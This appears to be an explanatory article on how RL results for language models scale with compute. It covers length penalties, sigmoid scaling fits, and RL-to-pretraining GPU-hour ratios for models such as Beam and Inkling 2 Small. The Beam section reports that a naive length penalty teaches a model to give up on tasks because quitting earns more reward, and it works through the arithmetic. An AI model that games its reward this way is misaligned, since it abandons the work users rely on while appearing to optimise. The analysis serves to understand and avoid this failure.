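The reply also argues that the cost of achieving a given result falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a factor of five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and credits smaller models, more concise reasoning, better software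 and cheaper hardware.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that the cost of completing a benchmark fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. This cost includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI had earlier reported that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but those were prices per token, and in its reply to Ord it calls them poor evidence for this question.

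If the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a model whose answers cost 30 times as much would return to the old cost per question in about 18 to 25 months. This helps customers who need a fixed level of ability and can wait, but those who always want the best available model keep paying for long answers, as Ord expected. Epoch AI adds that the trend could slow, since very small models may never become good agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of distilled models.

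### Rewarding shorter answers

RL can also make answers shorter. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave correct answers a slightly lower reward when they were long:

R = 1[correct] × ( 1 − α σ( (L − m) / s ) )

L is the answer's length in tokens, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. A wrong answer gets 0, however short it is. Because the penalty depends on the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, hard problems can still have long solutions.

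They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1:

| Benchmark | α | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.1 | about 4,000 | about 2,800 | −1% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | about 14,000 | about 9,000 | −2% |

On the easy GSM8K problems, the method could remove about half the tokens with similar accuracy. On MATH and AIME, answers also became shorter with no penalty (α = 0), so some of the saving there did not depend on the penalty. The strongest penalty (α = 0.4) shortened answers so quickly that accuracy fell more.

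Training took 100 steps and about 20 hours on eight GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours. If the 25,600 training answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the 2N and 6N rules imply that saving 1,200 tokens per answer would offset the computation used in training after about 340,000 questions. A public chatbot could receive that many in a day. Simpler methods did not work as well. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers, or using DPO to prefer them, gave a worse trade-off than cutting the model off at a token limit.

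GRPO's usual formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When every answer in the group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so the division cancels the penalty's weight, α, and even a very weak penalty produces large advantages. When Arora and Zanette tried this formula, both length and accuracy fell sharply. They used RLOO's baseline without the division instead.

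Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 used a length penalty at about the same time, and Reflection's Beam model has since used one in a much larger run. Cognition's penalty on the cost of an attempt, used for SWE-2, has a similar purpose. A newer proposal, *IAPO* (2026), estimates how much each token contributes to reaching the correct answer and uses that estimate to train the model towards shorter reasoning. In principle, this would remove a third check of the same sum but keep a long, necessary calculation, whereas a penalty on total length cannot distinguish between the two.

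## October 2025 to July 2026: measuring how results grow with reinforcement learning compute

Ord had to infer the returns to RL from charts with no numbers on their compute axes. From October 2025, researchers published experiments designed to measure those returns directly. They wanted a scaling law for RL, which is a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts the result of a large one. Pretraining had had scaling laws since 2020.

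### Why pretraining had scaling laws first

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, falls with pretraining compute C as a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, which is 0.89 (an 11% cut) when α is 0.05. The results form a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so a developer can extend the line from small models to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it.

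Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), explains why RL had no scaling laws like those for pretraining. Pretraining loss is a stable measure because it averages over a large, varied sample of text, and pretraining compute is easy to count at 6N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. RL researchers usually measure accuracy on one kind of problem, so their results depend on which problems they choose. RL compute includes both generation and updates, and some researchers count it in FLOP while others count it in GPU-hours. RL also has more settings and no standard recipe, and a bad choice can make a run collapse partway through.

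Because of that risk, RL researchers need to predict both how a single run will continue and how a larger model will compare with smaller ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), whose work Wolfe summarises, did both for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the error rate in mathematics and could predict the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because each step used less compute, so it could train for more steps.

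A power law of this kind implies that errors shrink towards zero if training continues long enough, but RL runs often level off well before errors get close to zero.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how runs level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each run:

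R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to make half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.

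| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 hours, this run would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a developer who extended the line would expect 0.73 at a million hours. The return on a given budget depends heavily on where the run is on the curve.

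Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 others from the same collection for testing. The model answered each of these 16 times every 100 training steps. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a predicted ceiling of 0.645. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results closely followed the prediction. The full run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, but on faster chips.

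Fitting a power law to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 without the first 5,000 hours. The sigmoid fit gave 0.645 in both cases.

The test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve, with a midpoint of 10,909 hours and an exponent of 1.70, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can use the method to recognize when a run is nearly finished, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict the ceiling from the early, steep part of the curve. A second test gave slightly stronger evidence for early prediction, because a fit to the first 16,000 hours of training Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, predicted the results up to 45,000 hours.

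The fitted exponents are also relevant to Ord's straight lines. With an exponent of 1.9, a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with about ten times more compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 chart rises steadily over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so it probably doesn't show a single curve of this kind. OpenAI may have raised the ceiling along the way with better data, longer answers or a different recipe.

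### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

A developer can offset slow progress by training for longer, but longer training can't take a run past its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues therefore chose settings mainly for their effect on the ceiling, A, and used speed to decide between settings with similar ceilings. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so the researchers treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

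They began with a version of GRPO and changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Computing the network's final layer in 32-bit precision in both the generation and training software reduced the mismatch between them and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling. CISPO, an alternative to GRPO's clipping, keeps every token in the update and caps each token's weight, as truncated importance sampling does. It reached a clearly higher ceiling than the clipped loss from *DAPO* and was less sensitive to where the limit was set. GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, did almost as well but sometimes diverged mid-run.

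Other changes mostly affected how fast training approached its performance ceiling. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as a system that alternates between generating and training, but sooner. The method used to scale the advantages made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. It also leaves out groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. To check the recipe, they put back one original setting at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the versions all had about the same ceiling but differed in speed. Even the 32-bit final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

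A setting's effect on the ceiling therefore depends on the other settings. Higher precision matters much more with a loss function that is sensitive to mismatched probabilities than with one that tolerates them. The first set of ceilings is also less certain, because those runs were short and the original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours. The fitted curve can't predict a collapse. Khatri and colleagues found the share of answers cut off at the length limit to be a more useful warning sign, because training usually broke down when it reached 10 to 15%.

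Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the ceiling of the full recipe. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted curves.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Exponent | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Same, 32,000-token answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
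| Same, batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

Longer answers or larger batches raised the model's performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed four to five times as many GPU-hours to get most of the way there. A developer with 5,000 GPU-hours would get better results with the standard settings. Scout, a larger model, used RL compute much more efficiently. It passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, although it had cost more to pretrain.

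### Dividing a sampling budget

A developer who knows the total budget still has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget as the number of answers the model generates:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of answers to each problem, and M is the number of updates. With a million answers in total and 32 problems per batch, a developer could make 3,906 updates with 8 answers per problem, 488 with 64, or 61 with 512.

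Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to compare such choices, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained separately on easy problems, which the model initially solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, and on hard ones, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts.

The best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with more answers per problem improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer and gained more overall. On the easy problems, with 32 problems per batch, the best number rose to 512, and using 2,048 brought no further improvement. On the hard problems it levelled off sooner. The model never solved many of those problems, so it learned nothing from extra answers to them, and more frequent updates on the solvable ones were a better use of the budget.

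More answers per problem make each update less noisy, but Cheng and colleagues think the pattern also arises because an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. The model's pass rate on some easy problems fell from at least 30% to near zero during training. Progress was more even across problems when the model generated 128 answers to each instead of 8, with the same total budget.

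On easy problems, large groups mainly raised the chance that all of four attempts would succeed, while on hard problems they mainly raised the chance that at least one would. A developer whose users see a single answer might therefore choose a different group size from a developer who can generate several answers and test them.

The number of problems per batch, B_p, mattered less than n. On the easy set, changing n shifted the validation score by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for B_p. On the hard set, the shifts were up to 3.1% and 2.2%. Cheng and colleagues recommend finding the best n from small runs, choosing the smallest B_p that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

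Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32. They also kept the total batch at 768 answers, so more answers per problem meant fewer problems. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range. Their exact numbers don't apply to other projects, because the point at which the best number of answers per problem levelled off changed with the model and the problems. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, for example, the best number levelled off at 256, and raising it to 512 led to overfitting.

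### Pretraining and RL in one formula

The sigmoid describes RL on an existing model. A developer starting from scratch also has to decide how much of the budget to spend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because running enough combinations on full-size language models would cost too much.

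The researchers pretrained small networks on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the networks to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A network earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution. The main analysis covers 36 RL runs on networks of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, which had been trained on different amounts of chess data before RL began.

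Few of these runs lasted long enough to show a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the middle of the sigmoid:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the result at that reference amount and depends only on L, the loss after pretraining. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of parameters, N, and more strongly with the number of pretraining tokens, T.

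Pretraining therefore helps in two ways. A network with a lower loss scores higher after the same amount of RL, and one trained on more games also improves faster as RL compute increases. In the fits, ten times more pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' results on language models.

Shen and colleagues combined the formula with a law for pretraining loss to find the best split of each compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter network became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter network did. With a small budget, the network is too weak for RL to work well. As the budget grows, additional pretraining lowers the loss less, and RL becomes the better use of additional compute.

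That result holds for success on the first attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, RL added little for the larger networks, and additional pretraining often helped more. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These results give some support to both sides of the April 2025 dispute.

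### Why the chess result doesn't set a frontier budget

The search covered total budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. By the 6N rule, pretraining a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 6,000 times as much.

The formula was already less accurate for the largest network tested. When Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of one size and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes. It was 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter network, which is only 3.4 times as large as the next one down. They warn readers to expect at least that much error in predictions for still larger networks.

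The straight line is a bigger problem because it has no ceiling, whereas f levels off as the pretraining loss approaches its minimum. The line approximates the middle of a sigmoid reasonably well, but far outside the data, the formula could favour RL simply because it lets RL gains continue for ever. Shen and colleagues could estimate RL ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter networks, where they ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher after better pretraining.

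Loss in chess also fell much faster with additional data than it does for text, which changes the value of more pretraining and therefore the best split between pretraining and RL. The same two effects of pretraining appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but testing a single model size can't show how the best RL share changes with scale.

The 28% is a share of FLOP. If RL achieves a third of pretraining's utilisation, 28% of the FLOP takes 54% of the GPU-hours, so a developer who pays by the hour should use a smaller share of the FLOP for RL than the formula gives. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact share, because even in the chess experiments a fairly wide range of divisions gave almost the same predicted score.

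### MAI-Thinking-1: a long climb with restarts

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) shows how results grew with RL in a full-size model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI started RL from a model that had never been trained on written reasoning, and reports steady gains on a logarithmic scale over thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

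The gains in mathematics and science came from a series of RL runs. Early on, small numerical differences between the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model built up until a run collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the weights had been damaged many steps before the scores fell. The team instead collected about a million of the model's own reasoning traces, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same method to transfer the gains to newer pretrained models.

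The team also raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Later steps therefore probably used much more compute than early ones, and a line that is straight when plotted against the number of steps would bend when plotted against compute. The AIME line also has to flatten soon because only three points are left to gain. Microsoft AI doesn't report a forecast made partway through training, so its curves show that RL kept working at this scale, but not whether anyone could have predicted the result.

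Some of its choices match the smaller studies. In line with Cheng and colleagues' advice for large budgets, the model wrote 128 answers to each problem it trained on, compared with 16 for R1-Zero. To save compute, it first wrote 16 and wrote the rest only if between 5% and 80% of those were correct. The largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, 4,096 of them for generation, or more than five generating chips for each training chip, compared with four in Khatri and colleagues' standard runs.

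### From held-out problems to other tasks

Most of these curves measure success on problems held out from the training collection. Rising scores show that the model has learned more than the answers to particular questions. The curves are also smooth, because a thousand problems with 16 answers each produce much less noise than the 30 problems of an AIME. But they don't show how well the skill carries over to other kinds of problems.

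Khatri and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 generally rose along with the held-out scores. In runs with small batches, however, results on outside tests stopped improving while the held-out curve continued to rise, so a developer watching only that curve would have kept paying for training that no longer helped elsewhere. When they trained one model on mathematics and programming together, each subject followed its own sigmoid, so the mathematics curve could not have been used in place of the programming one.

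Improving a model on one set of problems can make it worse at another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 initial attempts, it became much worse at easier problems of the same general kind. Replacing half the training set with easier problems prevented most of the decline and only slightly reduced the gain on the hard ones.

Transfer between subjects can also go in only one direction. Microsoft AI found that adding mathematics, science and contest programming to its software agent's training improved its tool use. Training on the agent tasks did not affect its performance in those subjects.

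The model's RL training covered software repair with a command line and a file editor, but not environments built for general terminal work. On SWE-Bench Verified, which resembles that training, the finished model was 6 points behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers a wider range of command-line tasks, it scored 46.0% and was 13 points behind. The wider gap is what one would expect if much of the gain from RL was limited to tasks like those in its training, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic's training data is not public.

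## 2026: models that spent more GPU time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining

In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that the money AI companies spent on RL was "generally small", especially compared with pretraining. They described obstacles that kept RL from catching up, including rewards that are hard to define and practice software that has to run reliably for hours on separate servers. RL's share has clearly risen since then for large models, although few developers have published figures and those figures come in different units.

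DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1's RL. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than pretraining the underlying model. Cursor did not publish either amount. Both statements cover all post-training, which includes some fine-tuning as well as RL.

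In December 2026, Lambert compared the GPU-hours spent on RL and pretraining for two newer models. He estimated that RL used more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining for Reflection AI's Beam, and about four times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

### Beam

Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in October 2026. It pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, then ran RL for about four weeks on about 10,500 of the same chips. If all of those chips ran the whole time, RL took 7.1 million GPU-hours. Lambert took four weeks as the upper limit for pretraining, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the exact duration, 21.9 days. The ratio of RL to pretraining GPU-hours also depends on which hours count as pretraining.

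| Pretraining hours included | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's upper limit of four weeks | 4.1 million | 1.7 |
| The actual 21.9 days | 3.2 million | 2.2 |
| The same, less 1.7 days when the cluster did other work | 3.0 million | 2.4 |
| 21.9 days plus 94 hours of mid-training, assuming 6,144 GPUs | 3.8 million | 1.9 |

The figure of 7.1 million hours is probably too high, because it is based on the peak of about 10,500 GPUs. At that point 1,920 were training and 8,576 were generating text, but Reflection changed the number of training GPUs during the run, and the number of generating GPUs per training GPU varied between 3.9 and 5.4. RL would have taken less GPU time than pretraining only if it had averaged fewer than 4,800 GPUs, less than half the peak. It is therefore fairly safe to say that RL took more GPU time, but not that it took twice as much.

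The number of rollouts in the four-week run is also somewhat uncertain. Reflection says there were more than 100 million. In its more detailed account of the infrastructure, it counts more than 80 million in 12 production jobs, and exceeds 100 million only by including preliminary experiments and a later round of distillation.

These rollouts included long tasks such as repairing software and working at a command line. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and 2% took longer than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. A synchronous system would have left thousands of GPUs idle until that rollout finished. Reflection instead kept generating while it trained, and loaded new weights in the middle of rollouts, as PipelineRL does. On average, the tokens used for training came from a policy five versions old.

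Reflection also measured the KL divergence between the generating policy's probabilities and the trainer's. Just after a restart, when both used the same weights, the divergence was about 40% of its usual level. Software differences therefore still caused a noticeable mismatch, even though Reflection recorded which experts each token used and used the same ones in training, but stale weights seem to have caused more of it.

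### Paying for brevity

The reward included a length penalty to keep Beam from using unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, says in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) that if this is done naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens than working.

For example, suppose success earns a reward of 1 and every 10,000 tokens subtract 0.1. If a serious attempt takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, it earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average. Giving up at once earns almost 0, so the model learns to give up. If the success rate rises to 80%, a serious attempt earns 0.2 on average, which is more than giving up does. Arora and Zanette avoided this problem by penalising length only in correct answers, but Reflection penalised the length of failed attempts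 too. Antonoglou told Marshall that the solution was to do a very large amount of RL, so that the model learns to solve tasks and stay brief.

The results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, support him. After RL, the model scored higher at similar answer lengths and could match its earlier scores with fewer tokens. Ord had argued that RL helps mainly by making long answers useful, and Beam's training also did this by extending the range over which longer answers raised the score.

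At the highest effort setting, Beam solved 35% of the DeepSWE tasks on the first attempt 79% of the way through the run, and 41% at the end. Reflection reports that scores kept improving with more RL compute and showed no sign of a plateau. But Reflection also changed the mixture of training tasks five times, and introduced a harder set of software tasks at the 83% mark. Some of the late gain may come from better tasks, so we can't predict from the curve what another four weeks would have added.

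The run also provides some evidence that training in some subjects can improve performance in others. For about a quarter of the run, Reflection trained only on mathematics, science and contest programming, and software engineering scores held steady. The score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1% to 57.9% before Reflection added any search or browsing tasks. This is more encouraging than Microsoft AI's result, in which training on agent tasks did not improve mathematics or science, but the BrowseComp gain is from one benchmark in one run.

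The network trained during these four weeks was a specialist in reasoning and agent work, not the model Reflection released. Reflection trained a second specialist for conversation and safety, then distilled both into a single student. The student scored 40.2% on DeepSWE, compared with the first specialist's 43.4%, but did slightly better on several other programming tests. The 7.1 million GPU-hours appear to leave out the second specialist's RL and the distillation.

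### More hours, but probably less arithmetic

RL accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the GPU-hours, as Lambert warns, and Beam's figures are detailed enough to estimate the difference.

At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the GPU's 16-bit peak. At that speed, the 7.1 million GPU-hours spent on RL could supply 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL would therefore have used as much compute as pretraining if its overall utilisation had been about 6%.

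Reflection does not report utilisation for RL, but other projects suggest that 6% would be high. The figures for Olmo 3 imply roughly 1.4%. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts post-training utilisation for a smaller model at "well below 10%".

The number of rollouts leads to the same conclusion. If the system generates each token once and trains on it once, it uses 8N FLOP per token. The 80 million rollouts would then have to average about 220,000 tokens each to match the arithmetic used in pretraining. Generating that many tokens in a 12-minute rollout would require more than 300 tokens per second, with no pauses for tools. If the average were 30,000 tokens, RL would have used only 13% as much arithmetic as pretraining, at a utilisation of 0.8%.

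That last case relies on a guess about length, and the sum omits some work. After each weight update, the system reprocesses the earlier text of a rollout before its next turn. It also processes tool output, and a separate model judges some of the results. This work could add many FLOP, but Beam's RL probably still used fewer than pretraining while taking more than twice the GPU time.

Pretraining also wasted some of its hours. It reached 21% utilisation during steady running but averaged only about 13% over the whole 21.9 days. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, usually within ten minutes, and spent 77% of the elapsed time on steps that contributed to the final model. That share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after repairs to the system. If the whole run had gone that well, pretraining would have taken fewer hours, and the ratio of RL to pretraining would have been even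 higher for the same amount of RL.

Long texts also lower measured utilisation, even without generation. Beam's mid-training ran at 13.7% utilisation with passages of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with passages of 512,000. Part of the drop is an artefact of Reflection's 6N count, which leaves out attention computation.

A ratio of GPU-hours omits other hardware, such as the CPUs that run sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can run programs safely. Pretraining needs nothing comparable while it runs. Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments. According to Marshall, the sandboxes used up to 883,006 virtual CPUs in 23 clusters.

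### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and credits its improvement partly to more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run". The run included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks and, according to Lambert, used 2,048 GPUs for nine days, or about 440,000 GPU-hours.

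The ratio of four is less certain, because the company said that pretraining took under three days but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500, which gives at most 110,000 GPU-hours. If pretraining used the same 2,048 GPUs as RL, the ratio falls to three. It would drop below one only if pretraining used more than 6,144 GPUs for the full three days.

Lambert's figure of 1,500 GPUs may be too low. If the GPUs were as fast as Beam's and ran at its steady utilisation of 21%, 110,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train 17 billion active parameters on about 1.8 trillion tokens. Beam was trained on 13 times as many tokens. Thinking Machines may have pretrained on much less text, or its processors may have worked faster at lower precision. Otherwise it must have used more GPUs than Lambert assumed.

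Inkling 2 Small shows that a high ratio of RL to pretraining GPU time doesn't require an enormous RL run. Beam's RL run used about 16 times as many GPU-hours, yet Beam does worse on the benchmarks with results for both models. Thinking Machines Lab reports 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small on DeepSWE 1.1, against 40.2% for Beam. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives Beam's score as 18, eleventh of the 12 open-weight models on its list.

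The comparison is imperfect because the two companies may have tested their models with different software and effort settings, and because Reflection designed Beam to use few tokens, which can lower its scores. But the gap is wide enough to show that GPU-hours spent on RL are a poor guide to a model's quality. Quality also depends on how good the pretrained model and the practice tasks are, which the ratio of RL to pretraining GPU time doesn't measure.

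### When several models share one base

Calculating the ratio of RL to pretraining GPU time for a single model assumes that no other model shares its pretraining. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL drove its models' gains for 18 months.

Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute for pretraining, then builds three models from the result with 0.5 units of RL each. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 0.5 for each model but 1.5 for the three together, because the developer pretrained only once. Both ratios are correct, but only the second describes the developer's total compute use.

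Cursor built Composer 1.5 by running about 20 times more RL on the same pretrained model it had used for the previous version. Companies that start from somebody else's open model, as Cognition did for SWE-2, pay nothing for pretraining.

An RL run can also improve later models. Microsoft AI transferred the gains from earlier RL runs to newer pretrained models by fine-tuning the newer models on reasoning traces. If a developer does this and reports only the last RL run, the ratio of RL to pretraining GPU time understates how much RL went into the model.

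### The runs that nobody releases

The ratios above mostly compare final runs, which account for a minority of research spending. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development went into the final training of released models. They used documents from stock market listings for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI for OpenAI.

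| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, its share falls to 12.2%, though this is an underestimate because the calculation still includes research spending on video.

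These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of FLOP would differ. The periods also end before the large RL runs of 2026.

If a developer's final runs use 1 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 2 million for RL, and these make up 10% of its total, another 27 million hours go elsewhere. If most of those hours go to pretraining experiments, the developer uses more GPU time on pretraining than on RL overall, even though its published ratio of RL to pretraining is two. The opposite is just as possible, since experiments and failed attempts can also take up most of the compute for RL, as they did for Olmo 3.

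### Estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI

An estimate for whole companies avoids this problem but relies on outside analysts. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart, via the news site OfficeChai, that divides the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI by type of work. In the first quarter of 2024, pretraining accounted for 67% and post-training and RL together for 5%. By the fourth quarter of 2026, the shares are 7% and 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

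At the end of that period, the two companies would be spending nearly eight times as much compute on post-training and RL as on pretraining, a higher ratio than Lambert gives for either Beam or Inkling 2 Small. However, this ratio covers more than RL, since post-training also includes fine-tuning and distillation. If both the chart and Patel and AJ's description of mid-2025 are right, most of the change happened in about 18 months.

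Pretraining's share fell by a factor of 9.6, from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, but the companies were still doing more pretraining at the end of that period if their total compute grew more than tenfold. The chart also combines two companies that may have followed different paths. SemiAnalysis itself says OpenAI had trouble with pretraining for part of this period, while Anthropic made significant gains from scaling it up.

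### Where RL is still a small part of the bill

Smaller developers can have a very different balance. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe how the company Gnani.AI adapted an Nvidia model to eight Indian languages. The model has 32 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. They published the GPU-hours for each stage that led to the released version:

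| Stage | H200 GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new vocabulary | 139 | 0.3% |
| Further pretraining | about 35,100 | 66% |
| SFT | about 17,200 | 32% |
| RL | 763 | 1.4% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 8 | less than 0.1% |

The total of about 53,200 hours excludes discarded runs, tests, experimental versions and Nvidia's original pretraining. Including that pretraining would make RL's share even smaller. *EngGPT2* reports a similar balance for a pipeline that includes pretraining, where all of post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours.

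The difference arises partly because Gnani.AI needed its model to read and write languages that the original handled poorly, which takes a lot of text. RL could then improve mathematics, science and instruction following in only 40 steps. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 763 hours would cost about $1,500.

Even this short run had a large side effect. When Raj and colleagues tested the model on extracting answers from passages in Indian languages, they found that the run had raised the share of answers in English from 8.7% to 91.7%. The reward was based on whether answers were correct, not on their language. When they added a language requirement in a separate experiment, the model went back to answering in the language of the question.

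## 2026: the cost of practice tasks, sandboxes and reliable grading

Gnani.AI found that a reward has to cover everything the developer wants. Designing one takes skill, and cheaper GPU time does not make that work cheaper. A single practice task for an AI agent usually costs $200 to $2,000, roughly 40 to 400 times the cost of PocketRL's entire $4.71 training run. The task prices come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter published by Epoch AI.

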